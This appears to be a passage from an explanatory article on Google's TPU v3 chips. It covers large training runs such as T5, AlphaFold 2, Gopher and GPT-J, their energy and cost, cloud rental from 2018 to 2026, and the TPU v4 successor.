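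The largest T5 model far exceeded the memory limit. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) treated every language task as turning input text into output text, and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters. At four bytes each, 11 billion weights take up 44 GB, not counting the intermediate results and Adam-style running averages that training must also store.

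Raffel and colleagues therefore added model parallelism, using Google's Mesh TensorFlow library. Model parallelism divides a layer's weight matrix among several cores. Each core multiplies the input by its own part of the matrix, and the cores combine their results before the next layer begins. Each group of cores holds one copy of the model, and many such groups share the batch as before. This requires more communication than data parallelism's one all-reduce per step, because the cores must exchange data within the layers on both the forward and backward passes. The direct links between TPU chips made this extra communication practical.

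Google trained T5 on slices of TPU v3 pods. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest model trained on 512 chips for 20 days. *Primer* (2021) gives a consistent figure of 10,249 chip-days for the same run. The run required 4.05 × 10²² operations, and each chip averaged 45.6 teraFLOPS, or 37 percent of its peak.

### AlphaFold 2: a sixteenth of a pod

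DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a blind test on structures that biologists had determined but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on only 128 TPU v3 cores, or 64 chips, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The first stage took about a week and covered about 10 million training samples, each a stretch of 256 amino acids. Fine-tuning on stretches of 384 took about four more days. Each core handled one sample at a time, so the first stage works out at nearly eight seconds per step. The steps were slow partly because the network keeps a table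 with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which grows with the square of the protein's length.

Jumper and colleagues do not give a count of operations, but the ceiling is easy to work out:

64 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ per second × 950,400 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations

The real figure for this run must be lower, but the project used more than one run. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model to predict structures for about 356,000 further proteins, added those predictions to the training data, and then trained five final models. Six full-length runs would have a combined ceiling of 4.5 × 10²², about equal to the actual total for the single T5 run, and the team's experiments would add to that. Even so, any research group able to rent 64 chips for 11 days had enough hardware for one training run. Using the model takes even less hardware, since a single V100 predicts the structure of a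 384-residue protein in about a minute once the input data are ready.

### Gopher: four pods for 38 days

Gopher was DeepMind's first very large language model, with 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens in November and December 2020, and described it in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The run used 4,096 v3 chips, or four full pods, for 920 hours.

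DeepMind stored each parameter as a 2-byte bf16 number. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, each a 4-byte number, so the total is 10 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 × 10¹² bytes. Rae and colleagues give this as 2.5 TiB, which would fill the memory of 160 cores before a single training example arrived. They fitted the model into the pods in four ways:

- They divided Adam's running averages among the cores, so that no two groups stored the same ones.
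- Within each pod, they combined data and model parallelism, as with T5.
- They threw away most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputed them during backpropagation. This added 33 percent to the arithmetic.
- Between pods, they used pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a consecutive block of the model's 80 layers.

The 2024 review *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* notes that DeepMind never published how many ways it split the layers inside a pod.

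In a pipeline, each pod runs the input through its own layers and sends the result to the next pod. If the whole batch moved through at once, three of the four pods would always be idle. Engineers avoid most of this idle time by cutting the batch into pieces, so that the first pod can start on the second piece while the second pod works on the first. Some pods are still idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each batch and empties at the end. But a pipeline sends data between pods only where one block of layers ends and the next begins, so it can run over a much slower network than model parallelism requires.

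Rae and colleagues found pipelining unnecessary up to the 1,024 chips of one pod, because data and model parallelism together took only about 10 percent of the time. With batches of 6 million tokens, Gopher's chips spent 51 percent of their time on the main matrix multiplications, 17 percent on recomputing discarded results, 9 percent on pipelining and 7 percent on model parallelism. Earlier in the run, when batches were half that size, the share of time lost to pipelining was about twice as high. Rae and colleagues call recomputation "an immense tax" and name more memory per chip as one remedy.

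Storing the weights in bf16 saved memory but hurt the model. Just above 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/128 apart. If the update for a weight of 1 is +1/1,280, ordinary rounding puts the weight back at 1, no matter how many times the update is repeated. DeepMind used stochastic rounding, which in this case moves the weight up to the next number with probability 1/10 and otherwise leaves it at 1, so the average change is correct.

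After the run, DeepMind found that many of Gopher's weights had still not changed for long periods. In tests on a 417-million-parameter model, stochastic rounding did better than ordinary rounding but worse than 32-bit training. The best solution was to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates, divided among the cores, and round it to bf16 for the forward pass. This matched the results of 32-bit training and ran 1.4 times as fast.

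Rae and colleagues count 6.31 × 10²³ operations for the training run, including recomputation. The four pods could have done 4,096 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip × 3,312,000 seconds ≈ 1.67 × 10²⁴ operations, so utilization was 38 percent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) excludes recomputation and gives 5.46 × 10²³, which would mean 33 percent utilization, but it assumes 325 billion tokens. With the 300 billion that Rae and colleagues report, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 5.04 × 10²³, or 30 percent.

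### Energy, and whether large models needed TPU v3

Google trained several other large models on single v3 pods. Two of them were GShard-600B, a translation model built with the software introduced in *GShard* (2020), and the Switch Transformer, described in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021). Both are sparse, meaning they send each token through only a small part of the network, so they can have many parameters and still need little arithmetic. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a conventional dialogue model, which Google trained on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days.

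Patterson and colleagues calculated the energy for most of these runs by multiplying the number of chips by the hours, average power per chip and data center overhead. The average for v3 was 283 watts, including each chip's share of the host computer, network and fans. The chip's design power is 450 watts. The table also includes GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on V100s in a Microsoft data center. Emissions are net of the carbon-free electricity that Google bought for the same grid and hour.

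| Model | Parameters | Chips | Days | Operations | Share of peak | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (t CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 512 v3 | 20 | 4.05 × 10²² | 37% | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 1,024 v3 | 30 | 1.12 × 10²³ | 34% | 232 | 96 |
| GShard-600B | 619 billion, sparse | 1,024 v3 | 3.1 | 1.33 × 10²² | 39% | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion, sparse | 1,024 v3 | 27 | 8.22 × 10²² | 28% | 179 | 59 |
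| Gopher | 280 billion | 4,096 v3 | 38 | 6.31 × 10²³ | 38% | about 1,150 | 380 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 1,024 v3 | 57.7 | under 6.3 × 10²³ | | about 440 | |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 10,000 V100 | 14.8 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 20% | 1,287 | 552 |

The Gopher energy figure follows from the power and overhead that Rae and colleagues used in their emissions estimate. The LaMDA figure is a rough estimate that assumes the same average power and a 10 percent overhead. Location affects emissions as much as hardware does. T5 used 3.6 times as much energy as GShard-600B but caused 11 times the emissions, because Google trained T5 in Taiwan and GShard-600B in North Carolina, where the electricity was cleaner.

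Models of this size did not require TPU v3, and GPT-3 is the best evidence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 as ten times the size of any earlier non-sparse model, and OpenAI finished training it on GPUs months before DeepMind began training Gopher. Other developers later used GPUs too. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists AI21's Jurassic-1 on 800 GPUs, Naver's Korean model HyperCLOVA on 1,024 Nvidia A100s, and Microsoft's 530-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on about 8,000 GPUs.

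There is better evidence that v3 reduced the chip time and energy needed to train large models. By their specifications, the V100 does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as v3, but in the training runs that Patterson and colleagues measured, v3 did twice as much per watt as the V100. Most of that team worked at Google, and their V100 figure for large models comes from the GPT-3 run alone. Gopher took 157,000 chip-days to train and GPT-3 took 148,000. GPT-3's reported total matches an estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which excludes recomputation. Counted the same way, Gopher's run did 1.6 times as much useful arithmetic in a similar number of chip-days, and about 1.8 times as much per megawatt-hour. The two chips were nearly equal in the MLPerf benchmarks, so much of the difference probably came from the network and software that kept thousands of them working together.

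## Cloud rental, replacement and continued service, 2018 to 2026

Google Cloud customers could first rent TPU v3 on 10 October 2018, five months after the announcement. The dates below come from Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. Google calls a service "beta" when anyone can try it but Google does not yet fully support it.

| Date | What customers could use |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2018 | Single v3 devices (four chips), in beta |
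| 31 January 2019 | Single v3 devices, generally available |
| 7 May 2019 | v3 pods and slices, in beta |
| 5 December 2019 | v3 pods and slices, generally available |
| 21 April 2020 | PyTorch on devices and pods |
| 20 August 2020 | PyTorch, generally available |
| 1 June 2021 | Direct access to the host computer |

The first customers had to write their programs in TensorFlow, Google's software library. Later support for PyTorch, a library developed by Facebook and already popular with researchers, opened the chip to many existing programs.

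Until June 2021, a customer rented an ordinary virtual machine and sent work from it over the network to the computer that hosted the TPU. A new arrangement that month gave customers full control of the host, so they could run their own code next to the chips, prepare training data there and debug a program line by line.

Google product manager Stone promoted the pod beta in *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods* by citing the drug company Recursion, which had cut a training run from more than 24 hours on its own cluster to 15 minutes on a pod. Stone did not give the size of Recursion's cluster, so the comparison reveals little about the chip.

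### What an hour cost

When the pods entered beta, the smallest v3 slice had 32 cores and cost $32 an hour, according to Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*. With two cores per chip, that was $2 per chip-hour. A 2020 copy of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* page lists the same rate for a single four-chip device, which cost $8 an hour. A preemptible device, which Google could take back at any time, cost $2.40 an hour.

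A v2 device cost $4.50 an hour. The v3 price was 1.78 times that, almost exactly v3's average speedup over v2 in Google's tests. A customer with a typical program therefore paid about the same for a job on either chip and got the result sooner on v3.

Slices came with more conditions than single devices. According to an early version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could use slices only on a temporary trial or under a one-year or three-year contract, and contract customers also paid for idle hours. The contracts lowered the price to $1.26 or $0.90 per chip-hour. A 2025 copy of Google Cloud's price list has the same three prices for v3 pods in the Netherlands, although Google had released newer chips in the six years between. Single devices there cost slightly more, at $2.20 per chip-hour.

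At the hourly rate, a full pod costs

1,024 chips × $2.00 = $2,048 per hour

A three-year contract for a v3 pod would come to about $24 million at list price. The 76-minute BERT run would have cost an outside customer about $2,600, the largest T5 run about $490,000 and Gopher about $7.5 million. These figures are calculated. In 2019 and 2020 Google gave prices for larger v3 slices only on request, and big customers may have paid less.

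### Free chips for researchers, and GPT-J

Academics and hobbyists could avoid these prices. In *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, Google Research offered researchers 1,000 free Cloud TPUs, initially v2 devices. Google later added v3 and renamed the program the TPU Research Cloud. Participants get the chips for a limited time and must share their results, though a blog post or published code is enough. They still pay for storage and ordinary virtual machines, costs that Google's *FAQ* describes as generally minimal. The program was still running in August 2026, but by then Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page no longer specified which TPU generations were available.

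GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, was one of the models to come out of the program. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released it in 2021 for anyone to download. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* and InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) both identify the hardware as a v3-256, which has 128 chips, or an eighth of a pod. Training took about five weeks and covered 402 billion tokens, which required 1.5 × 10²² operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $215,000.

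GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7 percent and the GPT-3 version 70.3 percent. New software helped make the run practical. Ben Wang wrote the code in JAX and had access to the host machines before Google opened them to everyone. GPT-J trained at 151,000 tokens per second, slightly faster than EleutherAI's previous model on the same slice, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

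The project's other lead, Komatsuzaki, reported that GPT-J used about 60 percent of the hardware's peak, but this is too high. Komatsuzaki took the slice's peak to be 13.4 petaFLOPS, based on Google's early rating of 105 teraFLOPS per chip. At 123 teraFLOPS per chip, the peak is 15.7 petaFLOPS. The measured 8.1 petaFLOPS, which includes recomputation, is 51 percent of that. Excluding recomputation and the attention arithmetic that such estimates usually leave out, the speed was 5.4 petaFLOPS, or 34 percent of peak, similar to Google's own large runs.

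### TPU v4 and the optical switches

Google put TPU v4 into service in 2020, and by December 2022 it was generally available on Google Cloud. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains that Google wanted another fourfold increase in pod size, to 4,096 chips. Google chose a 3D torus, in which each chip has six neighbors instead of four, because a 16-by-16-by-16 torus has 512 links across its middle, while a flat 64-by-64 torus has only 128.

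The larger pod also made the drawbacks of v3's fixed wiring harder to accept, and Google dealt with them by putting optical switches between the racks:

1. Each rack holds 64 chips, which electrical cables join into a cube of 4 by 4 by 4.
2. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing links, so 96 optical links leave the rack.
3. Links from opposite faces go to the same switch in pairs, which lets the switch close the rings of the torus. Each cube therefore connects to 48 switches.
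4. Each switch has 128 working ports, two for each of 64 cubes. The 48 switches together connect all 4,096 chips.

Inside a switch, tiny mirrors steer light from one fiber into another, and software can turn them within milliseconds. A customer who wants 256 chips can therefore use any four free cubes, wherever they are in the pod. Google could also start using each rack as soon as its 64 chips and their cables passed testing.

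The switches matter even more when something breaks, most often one of the ordinary computers that host the chips. A v3 pod has 128 hosts and a v4 pod has 1,024. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all the hosts in a v3 pod would be working at once 88 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a v4 pod. The optical switches let Google replace a cube that has a broken host with a spare cube. The whole optical network accounts for less than 5 percent of the v4 system's cost and less than 3 percent of its power.

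Users can also change the shape of a slice to suit their model. For one language model on 512 chips, Google's engineers got 2.3 times the speed of a novice's setup by changing the slice from 4 by 8 by 16 to 8 by 8 by 8 and splitting the model differently.

The v4 chip changed less than the network. Google moved from a 16-nanometer to a 7-nanometer process, doubled the number of matrix units to eight and raised the clock by 11 percent, bringing peak performance to 275 teraFLOPS. HBM capacity stayed at 32 GiB, but Google added 128 MiB of memory on the chip. On Google's production applications, v4 was 2.1 times as fast as v3 and did 2.7 times as much work per watt. About 40 percent of the efficiency gain came from the newer manufacturing process and the rest from better design.

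Most programs ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on TPU v4 as on a v3 slice of the same size. One recommendation model ran at least 3 times as fast, helped by twice as many SparseCores and a chip-to-chip network better suited to table lookups. A neural network of the kind used for speech or translation, with small weights, ran 3.3 times as fast because of v4's extra on-chip memory.

These results leave out large language models, which made up 31 percent of the training work on v4 in October 2022. Google had not optimized its own large language models for v3. Jouppi and colleagues add that v3's flat network made it hard to split such models efficiently and that Google had too few v3 chips to train them quickly. v3 could train a very large model, as it did with Gopher, so the objection is about how quickly it could do so.

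For cloud customers the improvement was smaller, because v4 cost $3.22 per chip-hour, 1.6 times the price of v3. It was 2.1 times as fast, so it did 1.3 times as much work per dollar.

### Still for rent in 2026

Google has not withdrawn TPU v3. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* still listed every size in the Netherlands, from a single device to the full 2,048-core pod, and single devices in Iowa. Google warns there that the larger sizes of any TPU are available "only in limited quantities". In September, Google Cloud's page on v3 gave no end date for support of any size.

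Google Cloud has kept v3 in service while withdrawing some Nvidia GPUs. It stopped supporting the P100, a GPU from 2016, on 15 September 2026. Under the terms in its *NVIDIA P100 end of support*, customers can no longer create or access machines that use the chip. Support for the T4, which came out the same year as v3, is due to end on 1 August 2027. But Google Cloud's shutdown schedule has no date for Volta, v3's main rival, so v3's continued service is not clear evidence that Google favors its own chips.

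### How long an AI chip stays useful

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in an onstage discussion in October 2025, "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization." People who argue that AI chips have long working lives often cite this remark. The venture capital firm a16z published the discussion as a recording, *Building the Real-World Infrastructure for AI, with Google, Cisco & a16z* (Patel, Vahdat and Raghuram, 2025), and as a transcript, *Surviving the AI Sprint*. The ages fit v2 and v3, which went into service in 2017 and 2018, though Vahdat did not name the generations.

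The remark is good evidence that a TPU can remain worth running for seven years, longer than the six years Jouppi and colleagues assume when they spread a TPU's manufacturing emissions over its life. The remark is weaker evidence about how long most chips last, because Vahdat did not mention how many of the original chips are still running, how often they fail or what work they do. Vahdat almost certainly meant by "utilization" that someone is using every available chip, since T5 and Gopher used less than 40 percent of v3's peak arithmetic.

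Vahdat was describing a shortage, in which users would prefer the newest chips but "they'll take whatever they can get". He expected it to last another three to five years. Old chips might look much less useful if supply caught up with demand.

Google can afford to keep v3 chips in service because their electricity costs little compared with the rental price. Patterson and colleagues report an average of 283 watts per chip. With 10 percent added for data center overhead and an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 3 cents per chip-hour. Google charges $0.90 to $2.00 per chip-hour, so even a heavily discounted price would cover the electricity, though Google also has to pay for space, repairs and staff.

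Newer chips do far more with the same electricity. The table compares v3 with the main later TPUs used for training, including the seventh-generation Ironwood, which became generally available on 31 March 2026. Prices are 2025 list prices for the Netherlands (v3), Oklahoma (v4) and Ohio (v5p).

| Chip | Peak, bf16 | Chips per pod | Peak per design watt, bf16 (v3 = 1) | Price per chip-hour | Peak operations per dollar |
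|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | 123 teraFLOPS | 1,024 | 1 | $2.00 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| TPU v4 | 275 teraFLOPS | 4,096 | 2.7 | $3.22 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| TPU v5p | 459 teraFLOPS | 8,960 | 2.9 | $4.20 | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ironwood | 2,307 teraFLOPS | 9,216 | about 8 | | |

In a 2026 table by Jouppi and colleagues, Ironwood's peak performance per watt is about 16 times that of v3. That figure uses an 8-bit format for Ironwood that v3 does not have. With both chips in bf16, the ratio is about 8. Both ratios use peak speed and design power, so the difference in real programs could be larger or smaller. If Ironwood reached the same share of its peak as v3 did, the T5 run that used 86 megawatt-hours would need about 11.

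At 3 cents an hour, this difference hardly matters to a company that can buy as much electricity as it wants, but Vahdat named power first among Google's constraints, along with land, permits and the supply chain. One Ironwood pod is designed to draw as much power as about 22 v3 pods and has roughly eight times their combined bf16 peak. When Google has spare Ironwoods but no spare power, every v3 pod it keeps running uses electricity that could do roughly eight times as much work. Switching off v3 pods would just leave that electricity unused if new chips were scarcer than power.
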